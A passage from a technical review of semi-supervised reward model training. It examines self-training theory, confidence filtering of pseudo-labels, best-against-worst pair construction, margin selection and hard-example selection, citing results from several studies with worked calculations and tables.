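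He, Zuo and colleagues found an example of learning across problems. They trained a model separately on each of six mathematics problems for which its most rewarded solution was usually wrong. Although training strengthened those mistakes, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because there were only two test problems and the model could also correct both by training on them directly. The same researchers found that in longer runs on a large set of problems, self-generated rewards, including majority votes, helped at first and then made the model worse.

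### The conditions in the theory

Several theorems give conditions under which self-training improves on the model that made the labels. The most relevant one is in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020). It covers any task in which each input has one true class. In this theorem, two inputs are neighbours if small, permitted changes could turn both into the same input, as with two slightly different crops of one photograph. The theorem has four main conditions.

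1. Neighbours nearly always belong to the same class.
2. The first model mislabels less than a third of each class.
3. Any small set of inputs in a class has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. The researchers call this expansion.
4. Training rewards the new model for fitting the pseudo-labels and also for giving neighbours the same answer.

The proof compares copying wrong labels with correcting them. If the new model copies a group of wrong labels, it must also give the wrong answer to the group's neighbours to be consistent. Expansion ensures that there are many neighbours and that most have correct pseudo-labels, so the model would have to contradict many labels. Correcting the few wrong labels contradicts fewer, so the best solution corrects most of them.

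If E is the expansion factor (or 1 divided by the first model's worst error rate on any class, if that is smaller), then

new error ≤ 2/(E − 1) × old error + 2E/(E − 1) × μ,

where μ is the share of inputs that a permitted change could move into another class. With E = 6, an old error of 15% and μ = 0, the new error is at most 6%. If μ is 5%, the limit rises to 18%, which is worse than the starting point, so the theorem no longer promises an improvement.

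The first condition is plausible for some preference pairs. If one reply to an angry customer is polite and the other is rude, changing a few words in each will rarely reverse the preference. The condition is implausible for mathematics and code, where changing one symbol can make the better solution the worse one. Paraphrasing a response is also riskier than cropping a photograph, because people judge responses partly on their wording.

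Swapping the order of the two responses, and the label to match, is always safe. But this gives each pair only one neighbour, so it can at most double the size of a set, and the theorem requires a factor above three. Swapping adds nothing for a model that scores each response separately, because the margin only changes sign.

Preference data also often violates the assumption of one true class, because annotators disagree about many pairs. The limit of one third on errors is more realistic, but it may not hold either. On the older human-labelled test sets, reward models disagree with about a third of the labels or more, though partly because the labels are noisy.

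Expansion may be the least plausible condition, because reward models make systematic errors. Suppose a model prefers the longer response whenever the shorter one is correct but plain. Most neighbours of such a pair are pairs of the same kind with the same wrong pseudo-label, so there are too few correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh the mistakes. Errors on photographs are more likely to be scattered, and Wei and colleagues used an image generator to show that misclassified pictures do have correctly classified neighbours. Checking whether expansion holds for preference pairs would require a similar test.

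The fourth condition depends on how the training loop is designed. The theorem does not cover a loop that fits pseudo-labels without rewarding consistent answers, even if the data are suitable.

In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) study two symmetric clusters of points, one for each class, and a model that separates them with a flat boundary. They prove that self-training on only unlabelled points brings the model as close as desired to the best possible boundary if the first model's error is below a fixed constant. This condition is much stricter than being better than chance, which is a common summary of what the theory requires of the first model.

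For bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters and the usual logistic loss, the theorem's formula gives a constant of at most about 0.08%. This limit comes from the proof, and self-training may well work with a much less accurate starting model, as it did on CIFAR-10. But the theorem doesn't cover a reward model that is wrong on a quarter of its pairs.

Frei and colleagues also rescale the weights to a fixed length after every step. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by scaling up all the weights, which widens every margin without changing any predictions. With the length fixed, training has to lower the loss by turning the boundary toward the sparsely populated region between the clusters. Ordinary reward model training doesn't fix the length of the weights. It also isn't clear that preference pairs have a sparse region between the classes, since close calls are common.

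Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) present a theorem specifically for preference data in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. Their method labels single responses instead of pairs, and calls a response a winner if its score exceeds a threshold. According to the theorem, if the scores of winning and losing responses are far enough apart, one threshold will, with high probability, separate all the winners in the labelled data from all the losers.

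With 1,000 labelled pairs and a 95% guarantee, the theorem's condition requires the average winner to score about 9 standard deviations above the average loser. If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a model that picks correctly 90% of the time has a gap of only about 1.8 standard deviations. A Bradley–Terry model's scores also have no common zero point across prompts, which makes a single threshold harder to justify. Lee and colleagues describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and in practice they choose the threshold that minimises the estimated number of mistakes. In experiments, their method trained with 1% of a preference dataset beat other methods trained with 10%. The theorem's condition almost certainly didn't hold there, so the theorem doesn't explain the result.

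### A guarantee of confidence

A self-rewarding language model writes responses, scores them itself and trains on the scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why repeating this process helps. In the paper's simplified version, a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. In each round, the model generates pairs of responses, computes the difference between their rewards, and trains on that difference with a variant of DPO.

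Their main theorem shows that the chance of the final model still giving too little probability to its "optimal" response falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs per round. It also shows that the influence of the starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. They define the optimal response as the one to which the model itself gives the highest probability, so the theorem guarantees that the model will become confident in that response, whether or not it is correct.

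Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference. They still describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the theorem doesn't show this. The theorem also assumes that the model's most likely response keeps a minimum probability, and a minimum lead over the runner-up, in every round, which a developer can't check before training.

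The theory adds little for preference pairs. It measures the difficulty of the starting point by averaging 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives its favourite response. When a model spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 possible responses, this average is about 1,000, and a single round of training on a similar number of pairs can fail. A reward model choosing between two responses always gives its favourite a probability of at least 0.5, so the average can't exceed 2. The problem that repeated rounds solve in the theory, a model with no clear favourite among many responses, therefore hardly arises. Real self-rewarding models often judge responses in a separate step, which the theorem doesn't cover. That step may use knowledge that isn't reflected in the probabilities the model assigns when writing responses.

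### Labels that fit together

A more promising explanation for gains without outside labels is that the model can choose many labels together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability. To compute it, the model predicts the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on. An answer that is likely on its own can be unlikely given the others, so searching for the most coherent set can change answers the model would have picked separately. On this account, the pretrained model already had the extra information, but labelling each example separately failed to use it.

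One experiment tested the idea on grade-school math problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. The model repeatedly re-answered 100 questions, using its current answers to some of the others as examples in the prompt. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy on separate questions rose from about 30% to 40%. Individual runs peaked at 45.9% on average, typically around round 20, and then declined, but a developer would need outside labels to know when to stop.

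The theory supports using a pretrained model to judge coherence. Within a family of methods that penalise complicated sets of answers, the best guaranteed accuracy comes from using the model that best matches the process generating the true answers. Qiu and colleagues caution that this guarantee is a lower limit for the worst cases, and that another method could do better in typical cases.

For preference pairs, coherence should help most with isolated mistakes, where one label contradicts the labels on similar pairs. It may not help with a systematic bias, such as always labeling the longer response as better. Each label is then easy to predict from the others, so the set could be highly coherent and still wrong.

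One experiment suggests that coherence can sometimes expose persuasive errors. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and convincing but incorrect ones to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each solution separately. When the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other, the honest ones scored higher. The false solutions shared no rule that would make them consistent, whereas a reward model's preference for length would be consistent across every pair.

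## Keeping only the labels the model is confident in

Confidence filtering discards doubtful labels, whereas searching for labels that fit together means revising them. The case for filtering depends on three claims: confident labels are right more often, wrong labels do more harm than missing ones, and the model can still learn something from the remaining pairs.

### The case for a threshold

A reward model's confidence helps predict whether its choice is right, though less reliably in mathematics. Discarding low-confidence labels therefore leaves fewer labels, but they are usually more accurate.

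A rough formula shows how these two effects trade off. If the errors are random and every pair is equally informative, n labels with accuracy a are worth about n(2a − 1)² perfect ones. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so the n labels pull the model toward the truth only as strongly as n(2a − 1) perfect labels would, but all n still add random scatter.

The overconfident model in the earlier calibration example labelled 1,000 pairs. Its labels were right 58% of the time at a confidence of 0.60, 70% at 0.80 and 80% at 0.95.

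| Labels used | Number | Share right | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 68% | 132 |
| Confidence of 0.80 or more | 600 | 75% | 150 |
| Confidence of 0.95 | 300 | 80% | 108 |

The moderate threshold does best, but only slightly better than no threshold, and the strict one does worst. Using all the labels and weighting each by 2a − 1 would beat every threshold, at about 166, but the developer would have to know how accurate the labels are at each level of confidence.

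Systematic errors don't follow this formula. If the model always picks the longer response, training on more of its labels reinforces that rule.

The hardest claim to defend is that the model learns something from the remaining pairs. When the model is 95% confident in its own label, the loss gradient with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of only 0.05, and the update strengthens a preference the model already has. Anything new must come from how that update changes the model's scores on other pairs. For example, if the accurate response in a confident pair also cites a source, training on that pair may raise the scores of other responses that cite sources.

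### From photographs to preference pairs

Confidence filtering was already common in image classification. In *FixMatch* (Sohn et al., 2020), a network classifies a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled photograph. If its confidence is at least 0.95, the network learns to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. The network can learn something new from its own label because the distorted copy is harder to classify.

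Reward model versions tend to leave out the distortion step. He et al. shuffle the order of the two responses, but otherwise their model trains on the same text it has just labelled. Heavy distortion would be risky, since changing a few words can change which response is better.

A fixed threshold also favors whatever the network learns first, so *FlexMatch* (2021) lowers the threshold for classes the network is learning slowly. Preference pairs have only two classes, "A is better" and "B is better", and shuffling the order of the responses makes them interchangeable. A developer would have to set separate thresholds by subject instead, such as one for code and one for everyday chat.

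Networks can be confident in wrong labels, so Rizve and colleagues (2021) ran the network several times with dropout and kept a label only if its confidence was high and the predictions varied little. Liu and colleagues adapted this idea in their ensemble filter. On three simulated robot-hand tasks, the pseudo-labels were right 85.4% of the time with no filter, 86.0% with a confidence threshold, 85.1% with a limit on variation and 87.4% with both.

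### Three reward models trained on their own labels

He and colleagues, whose procedure the first section described, ran the fullest test for language. They combined eight public datasets into a collection of about 700,000 pairs. They gave Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, 43,750 seed labels, a sixteenth of the total, and gave the smaller Gemma-2B a quarter. A third model, PairRM, has 0.4 billion parameters and was already a reward model, so it received no seed labels and labelled pairs from a different collection.

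All three ran for three rounds with a threshold of 0.8. Each round restarted from the original model and made one pass through the data, which limits overfitting. These are the average scores on RewardBench:

| Model | At the start | After seed labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 48.3 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
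| PairRM | 58.0 | – | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between training on the seed labels and training on the full set for Llama3-8B, and 76% for Gemma-2B. These gains are large for a method that adds no new information about people's preferences.

Llama3-8B scored 83.7 with a quarter of the outside labels and no self-training, according to the paper's appendix. Self-training from a sixteenth of the labels therefore did about as well as adding 131,000 outside labels. Those labels would cost about $131,000 from people, but at most about $1,300 from a leading AI model.

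The same result explains why He and colleagues gave Llama3-8B so few seed labels. They judged that a quarter of the data would leave little room for improvement. The jump from 68.8 to 84.2 therefore shows what self-training can do when outside labels are scarce. A developer with several times as many labels should expect a much smaller gain.

The two methods that averaged about 84 also had similar scores in each category. Self-training scored 98.3 on Chat, 59.2 on Chat Hard, 85.7 on Safety and 93.6 on Reasoning, while training on a quarter of the outside labels scored 98.0, 59.2, 84.4 and 93.3. One possible explanation is that Llama3-8B already had most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining and needed only enough training in comparing responses to use it. Confident pseudo-labels could provide that training even if they contained no new information.

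The scores for individual categories moved erratically. Gemma-2B's Reasoning score went from 51.6 after training on the seed labels to 41.4 after one round and 68.1 after two. The paper gives one score per round with no margin of error, so a difference of a point or two between rounds is weak evidence of a real change.

He and colleagues also tested whether the better reward model produced a better chatbot. They had Gemma-2B label a set of pairs twice, once after training on the seed labels and once after self-training, and used DPO to train a separate language model on each set of labels. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. The untrained model scored 1.41, the one trained on the seed model's labels 1.76, and the one trained on the self-trained model's labels 2.29. The order is encouraging, although all three scores are very low on a ten-point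 scale.

### Confidence before and after

For Llama3-8B, the number of pseudo-labels that passed the filter rose from about 51,000 in the first round to 308,000 in the third, and the seed labels' share of the training data fell from 46% to 12%. This growth isn't in itself evidence of progress, because training on hard pseudo-labels raises the model's confidence even when the labels are wrong.

The calibration curves are better evidence. After training on the seed labels, Gemma-2B was underconfident, so its picks were right more often than its confidence implied. After three rounds of self-training, its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, especially when its confidence was high. He et al. conclude that the model had not simply become more confident in its mistakes.

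That conclusion is reasonable for Gemma-2B, but only because the model started out underconfident, so becoming more confident brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. Underconfidence also made the 0.8 threshold safer than it looks, since labels just above it were probably right more than 80% of the time. If the model had started out overconfident, self-training could have made its calibration worse.

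### What happened on Chat Hard

Chat Hard is the RewardBench category most similar to the earlier pair about using 10% of the brain, because a reward model that favors polished writing will often choose the wrong response.

| Model | At the start | After seed labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.3 | 40.8 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
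| Gemma-2B | 50.0 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| PairRM | 53.3 | – | 43.2 | 38.4 | 43.0 | – |

Gemma-2B lost 14 points while training on outside labels, and self-training then barely changed its score. Even training on the full set of outside labels gave a score of only 37.5. A score so far below 50 means the model had learned a rule that is usually wrong on these pairs. He and colleagues attribute this to length: the better response tends to be longer in Chat and simpler in Chat Hard, and a small model has trouble learning both patterns.

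Llama3-8B also got worse after training on the seed labels, but self-training more than reversed the decline. A model can therefore recover from a bad rule by training on the labels it is confident in, at least if it is large enough.

PairRM is the case that looks like confirmation bias. After training only on its own labels, it chose correctly on about 47 fewer of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, though its Safety score rose from 39.8 to 88.9. He and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled data filled a gap in PairRM's safety training, but they don't explain how a model that chose wrongly on 60% of the safety tests could produce labels that improved its safety judgments. Perhaps it was right on the safety pairs that passed the filter. A developer would have needed outside labels to discover that self-training had improved PairRM on Safety and made it worse on Chat Hard.

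### Making pairs the model will be sure about

Filtering can only select from existing pairs, but the West-of-N method of Pace and colleagues creates clearer ones by matching the best of 64 responses to a prompt with the worst. With only two responses per prompt, the method is self-training with no filter.

A theorem supports the method. Let ε be the largest difference, over all pairs of responses, between the model's probability that the first response is better and the true probability. The proof has three steps.

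1. Suppose that for every prompt there is some pair with a certain winner. The model gives that winner a probability of at least 1 − ε.
2. With enough samples, the best and worst responses form the pair with the most confident label, so the model gives this label a probability of at least 1 − ε too.
3. The true probability can be lower by at most ε, so the label is right with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε.

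The guarantee is weak because ε must cover the model's worst error on any pair. If the model is 95% confident in the false answer about the brain and only 10% of people would choose it, ε is at least 0.85, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even an error of 0.26, as when the model gives 76% to one side of a true tie, brings the guarantee below 50%. The proof can't rely on the average error, which would be much smaller, because picking the highest and lowest scores tends to select the responses the model misjudges most. The assumption of a certain winner is also doubtful for matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better.

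The method can still work when the theorem guarantees little. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a reward model's score is 0.5 × quality + 0.87 × length, where quality and length are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that people care only about quality.

| | Two random responses | Best and worst of 64 |
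|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Label is right | 67% | 97% |
| Labelled winner is longer | 83% | nearly 100% |

Sampling 64 responses makes a mediocre labeller very accurate, but the labelled winner is then almost always longer as well as better. A new model trained on these pairs could predict the labels from length alone, so even nearly perfect labels could strengthen the length bias. The effect would be weaker if the errors came from many unrelated features instead of one.

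Pace and colleagues tested the method on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, using half of the human labels as the seed set. They measured each reward model's accuracy on human choices left out of its training. They also took the summary each reward model scored highest out of 64 and used a separate judge model to compare it with an ordinary summary.

| Training data | Accuracy on human choices | Favourite beats an ordinary summary |
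|---|---|---|
| Seed labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With plain self-training | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best-against-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best-against-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training made the model slightly worse, while West-of-N improved it on both measures. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points here and by up to about 2.3 points across Pace and colleagues' tests. By comparison, doubling the number of human labels adds about 1 point, according to an earlier result they cite. The human labels may have helped less because they were comparisons of responses from other language models. Gains were smaller where the first reward model was less accurate, as expected if the method depends on correct labels.

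Pace and colleagues further improved the reward model's accuracy and its choice among 64 responses by keeping only the best-against-worst pairs with the most confident labels. Removing pairs whose responses the language model was unlikely to write raised accuracy less but improved that choice more. They contrast the gain from keeping confident labels with an earlier study in which discarding uncertain human labels made a reward model worse, perhaps because a person's label on a close pair is still informative.

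They also repeated the process, using the reward model to improve the language model and then building new pairs from the improved model's responses. The gain in accuracy on human choices shrank, but the responses the reward model scored highest out of 64 kept improving, according to the model judges. Pace and colleagues attribute this to specialization, since the new pairs resemble the responses the reward model will have to score, while the human test set doesn't. That is plausible, but a bias shared by the reward model and the judge would produce the same pattern. New human comparisons of the latest responses could distinguish the two explanations.

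### How wide the margin should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the most confident pairs weren't the best. They generated 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and marked seven positions in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Pairing responses from two different positions gives 21 kinds of pair. They trained four language models with DPO on each kind, for a total of 84 trained models.

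The best results usually came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. Close pairs did much worse, with a win rate of 34.63% when the two responses were two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the mean.

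The maximum-against-minimum pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. Avoiding the very worst response as the loser seems to matter most. Their practical method uses the worst of only five responses as the loser and the best of all the responses as the winner. On a bell curve, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the loser probably doesn't need to be exactly two standard deviations below it.

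This finding is fairly easy to reconcile with West-of-N. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 responses are on average about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, close to the position Xiao and colleagues recommend. With 200 responses, they average about 2.7. Pace and colleagues saw no decline with up to 64 responses and didn't test more.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with image generators in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*. They made four images for each prompt, scored them with a reward model called ImageReward, and trained with DPO on different subsets of the six possible pairs. Training on the pairs with the largest score margin was fastest and gave the best final result. Using all the pairs came second, and using the pairs with the smallest margin came last.

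They explain the result with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first is clearly the best, but the order of the other three could easily be noise. DPO treats all six comparisons as equally certain, so it learns that the second image is better than the third and fourth.

The remedy keeps all four images and weights each by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average. The weights are about 1.7, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6, so training pushes the model strongly toward the first image and away from the other three by nearly equal amounts. This method outperformed training on the largest-margin pairs, which supports the earlier calculation that weighting can beat a threshold.

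In both studies, an existing reward model labeled the data used to train a chatbot or an image generator. The results therefore favor wide margins when the labels come from a separate, imperfect model. They don't directly show what happens when a reward model trains on its own labels, where a narrow margin is also a sign that the label may be wrong.

### What the filter removes

Filtering changes the mix of subjects as well as the number of labels. Suppose 70% of a pool is everyday chat and 30% is mathematics, and that 60% of the chat pairs pass the confidence threshold but only 10% of the mathematics pairs do. Mathematics then makes up less than 7% of the pseudo-labels, so the model gets little training on the subject where it needs to improve.

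Liu and colleagues warn that a stricter filter makes the labels more accurate but narrows the range of data, which can make the reward model worse. In their simulated control tests, raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 increased the score on a task with a robot hand and a pen from 127.0 to 130.6. On a walking task, the same change lowered the score from 78.4 to 70.6.

They also found that without the filter, the reward model's predictions on two movement tasks collapsed into a narrow range and became less accurate than those of a model trained on only 100 outside labels. With the filter, the controllers trained from the reward model scored 5.6% higher on average across the movement tasks. The best threshold was therefore between no filtering and very strict filtering, and it differed from task to task.

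Their theory doesn't account for this trade-off. It gives an upper bound on the reward model's error that depends on the share of wrong pseudo-labels, the number of pairs and the model's flexibility. Removing wrong labels lowers the bound, but no term in it rises when the remaining pairs cover fewer situations. The theorem therefore can't help a developer decide when a filter is too strict.

In some settings, filtering hardly matters. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for individual users, using 9 to 150 labelled pairs from each user and a large pool of single responses that no one had rated. For each user, they estimated how likely a response with a given score was to be preferred, and kept the response as a good or bad example if the estimate was confident enough.

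The scores had to be adjusted before a threshold could be applied, because they have no common zero point across prompts. If a reward model scores two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another 1 and 0, no single threshold separates the better response from the worse one in both pairs. Xu and colleagues added a penalty during training that keeps the average score of each labelled pair near zero, so that one threshold can work across prompts.

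With this adjustment, the unlabelled responses raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for users in the original training data, but without it they lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Changing the confidence threshold had a much smaller effect. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, accuracy varied by only 0.3 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5, which keeps essentially every label, did only 0.19 points worse than the usual setting of 0.6.

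One reason may be that only a small final layer of the reward model could change, which limits how much harm wrong labels can do. Unlabelled responses also added only about half a point in total in that setting, so the filter had little to improve. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can overrepresent easy responses, but they did not measure label accuracy for different kinds of response.

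With a fifth of the outside labels deliberately flipped, unlabelled responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 points when they all came from two other models. Self-training seems to help least with data from unfamiliar sources, which is where a developer would most like to avoid paying for labels.

The method of Lee and colleagues also has no confidence filter, since it uses a score threshold to label every response. It starts with the outside labels and gradually gives more weight to its own. Its strong results are further evidence that a filter isn't always necessary.

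### When the labeller is crude

The effect of a threshold is easiest to see when the labels are poor. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) labelled pairs of responses using simple clues such as length, readability and number of digits, which they combined into a probability with a statistical model. They then added increasing numbers of the most confident labels to a small set of outside labels and trained a reward model on each mixture.

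On UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, the model scored 61.3% with 2,419 outside labels. Adding the 1,890 labels the model was most confident in raised the score to 63.4%, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3%. On a corrected version of the dataset, adding a few hundred confident labels also raised the score slightly, while adding several thousand lowered it.

A plausible reason is that the clues were right on only about 57% of the UltraFeedback pairs, so a large number of these labels pulled the reward model's accuracy down toward that of the clues. A strict threshold limited this effect. On HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments where the clues were right 53% of the time, the extra labels helped only when the set of outside labels was very small.

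The exception was MT-Bench, where the clues were right on 68% of the pairs used to calibrate them. Adding 16,522 labels gave the best result there, raising the score from 71.2% to 78.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test set had only 386 examples and the extra pairs were newly generated, not taken from the same dataset. Still, the results suggest that the threshold should depend on how accurate the labeller is compared with the model it is teaching. In self-training the two start out equally accurate, and the filter makes the labeller more accurate only on the pairs it keeps.

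### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same reward model on its own most confident labels and, separately, on its least confident ones. He et al. don't compare their filter with random selection or with low-confidence pairs, even in the appendix, so their results show that self-training with a threshold of 0.8 works, but not how much of the gain comes from the threshold.

Other results suggest that their argument for filtering, that training on all the pseudo-labels would change nothing, is only roughly true. Using all the labels lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for Pace and colleagues, seriously hurt performance in the simulated movement tasks, and made almost no difference for Xu and colleagues.

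West-of-N comes closest to a direct test by comparing pairs drawn from 2 responses with pairs drawn from 64. The confident pairs, drawn from 64, work better than the ordinary ones, but the two sets contain different responses. The confident pairs are more accurately labelled and are also clearer examples of good and bad writing, and the experiment can't separate these advantages. It also includes no set of deliberately uncertain pairs.

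A direct test would need fairly little computing. He and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the whole collection in about 20 hours on one graphics processor, and they already had the hidden labels. An experimenter could have the model trained on the seed labels label the pool, then form four sets of equal size: the most confident pairs, the least confident pairs, a random sample, and pairs with confidence around 75%, where training on a calibrated model's own label moves it furthest toward the true label on average. Training on each set several times would show whether the differences between sets exceed the variation between runs.

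The experimenter could then repeat the training on the same four sets, using the hidden outside labels instead of the model's own. If the least confident pairs gave the worst results with the model's labels and the best with the outside labels, the source of the labels would explain the difference. If they gave the worst results both times, the pairs themselves would be poor training material, perhaps because many of them are ties.

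## Training on hard pairs when the labels come from outside the model

When a reward model is unsure about a pair, its own label is close to random, so confidence filtering discards the pair. An outside label can be right even where the model is unsure, which removes the main reason for discarding it. Researchers still disagree about whether the hardest pairs in a labelled dataset are the best or worst to train on.

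### Why hard examples might teach more

Let p be the probability the model gives to the labelled winner. Training pushes the margin toward the label with strength 1 − p, so a pair with p = 0.98 gives a push of only 0.02. In a dataset with 900 such pairs and 100 pairs with p = 0.6, the easy pairs give a total push of 18 and the harder ones give 40. Training on all 1,000 uses nine-tenths of the compute on pairs that provide less than a third of the push, and the imbalance gets worse as the model improves.

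Object detection has an extreme form of this problem, because a program that looks for cars in a photograph has to check thousands of positions, and nearly all of them contain only background. Online hard example mining, introduced in 2016, computes the loss at every candidate position but updates the network using only the positions with the highest loss. Focal loss, from 2017, keeps every example but gives the easy ones less weight. It multiplies the usual loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, the usual setting, an example with p = 0.9 has a hundredth of its usual loss, and one with p = 0.5 has a quarter.

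### When a high loss means a wrong label

Both methods rely on the labels being right. A high loss shows only that the model's prediction doesn't match the label, and either could be wrong. Researchers who work with noisy labels therefore often do the opposite and train on the examples with the lowest loss. Neural networks tend to learn the patterns that most labels follow before they memorise the exceptions, so wrong labels usually have high losses early in training. In co-teaching, a method from 2018, two networks train side by side and each picks low-loss examples for the other to train on, which makes it harder for either to reinforce its own mistakes.

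A short calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows when each approach makes sense. Suppose the model is calibrated, every pair has one right answer, and the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Let c be the model's confidence in its pick and a the labeller's accuracy. If the label contradicts the pick, the chance that the label is the wrong one is

c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a).

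| Confidence in the pick | Loss against the contradicting label | Label is wrong, if the labeller is 90% accurate | Label is wrong, if the labeller is 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 14% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 68% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 92% | 67% |

When the model and the label disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong if the model's confidence exceeds the labeller's accuracy. With a 90% accurate labeller, this happens when the loss is above 2.3. Most disputed pairs below that loss would correct the model and most above it would mislead the model, so the best training pairs would be hard ones, but not the hardest.

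This boundary shifts when the model is overconfident. If the model is confidently wrong about many similar pairs, as with the false answer about the brain, a label that contradicts it is more likely to be right than the table indicates. A rule that keeps only low-loss pairs would then discard the most useful corrections.

### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues favor hard pairs, keeping the 10% for which the winner's DPO score minus the loser's is lowest. The scores come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already trained on preferences. Qi and colleagues then use the selected pairs to train a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, as a reward model.

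The experiments used one dataset of human preferences, SHP, with 385,000 pairs, and three synthetic datasets with 61,000 to 100,000 pairs each. Each cell below gives RewardBench accuracy after training on the hardest 10% of pairs, a random 10%, and the full set, in that order.

| Dataset | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.7 / 78.7 / 82.0 | 63.4 / 51.6 / 60.4 | 80.6 / 77.0 / 79.1 | 55.3 / 55.9 / 56.2 |
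| Skywork | 88.0 / 86.6 / 86.0 | 77.9 / 64.3 / 68.9 | 84.5 / 77.8 / 80.1 | 61.4 / 63.4 / 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 81.0 / 78.4 / 79.5 | 64.3 / 59.8 / 60.3 | 76.3 / 73.8 / 74.2 | 69.0 / 68.9 / 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 80.6 / 71.5 / 72.9 | 71.0 / 69.4 / 71.3 | 82.2 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 69.9 / 75.6 / 77.2 |

Qi and colleagues state that their method beats the full set in over 67.5% of cases, but it wins on 10 of the 16 category scores, or 62.5%. Including the four overall scores makes it 11 of 20, or 55%. The paper calls the overall scores averages, but they don't match the averages of the four categories. The hard pairs beat the full set on one dataset out of four by the reported overall scores, and on three by a plain average of the categories.

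The comparison with a random 10% is more informative because it holds the amount of data fixed. Training on the hard pairs gives higher scores on Chat, Chat Hard and Safety for every dataset. The largest gains are on Chat Hard, where the better response is often the less polished one, so labels that contradict a model's usual preferences should be especially useful there.

The pattern is reversed on reasoning. Training on the full set gives the highest accuracy for all four datasets, and random pairs do better than hard ones for three. For Skywork, accuracy falls from 83.5 with the full set to 61.4 with the hard pairs, but a random 10% reaches only 63.4, so most of the loss comes from having less data. For RLHFlow, accuracy falls by less than 2 points with the random pairs and by more than 7 with the hard ones, so most of the loss comes from the choice of pairs. Perhaps the hardest pairs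 contained too little code and mathematics, or too many wrong labels on those subjects.

The selected responses were also longer than average. To check whether length explained the gains, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest 10% of the Skywork pairs. It scored 73.0 overall, compared with 71.9 for random pairs and 75.9 for the hard ones, so length accounts for at most about a quarter of the advantage.

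The argument for the method doesn't fit its selection rule well. Qi and colleagues reason that the gradient is largest when the gap is zero, but this holds only if negative gaps are ignored. At a gap of −3, where the model scores the labelled loser well above the winner, the gradient's magnitude is 0.95, compared with 0.5 at zero. They set negative gaps aside in the argument as signs of a reversed preference, but their method selects the pairs with the most negative gaps first. If the selecting model ranks more than 10% of the pairs opposite to their labels, every pair in the chosen tenth has a negative gap. That is likely for SHP at least, since reward models' rankings often contradict about a third of human labels. The "hard" set would then contain no close calls.

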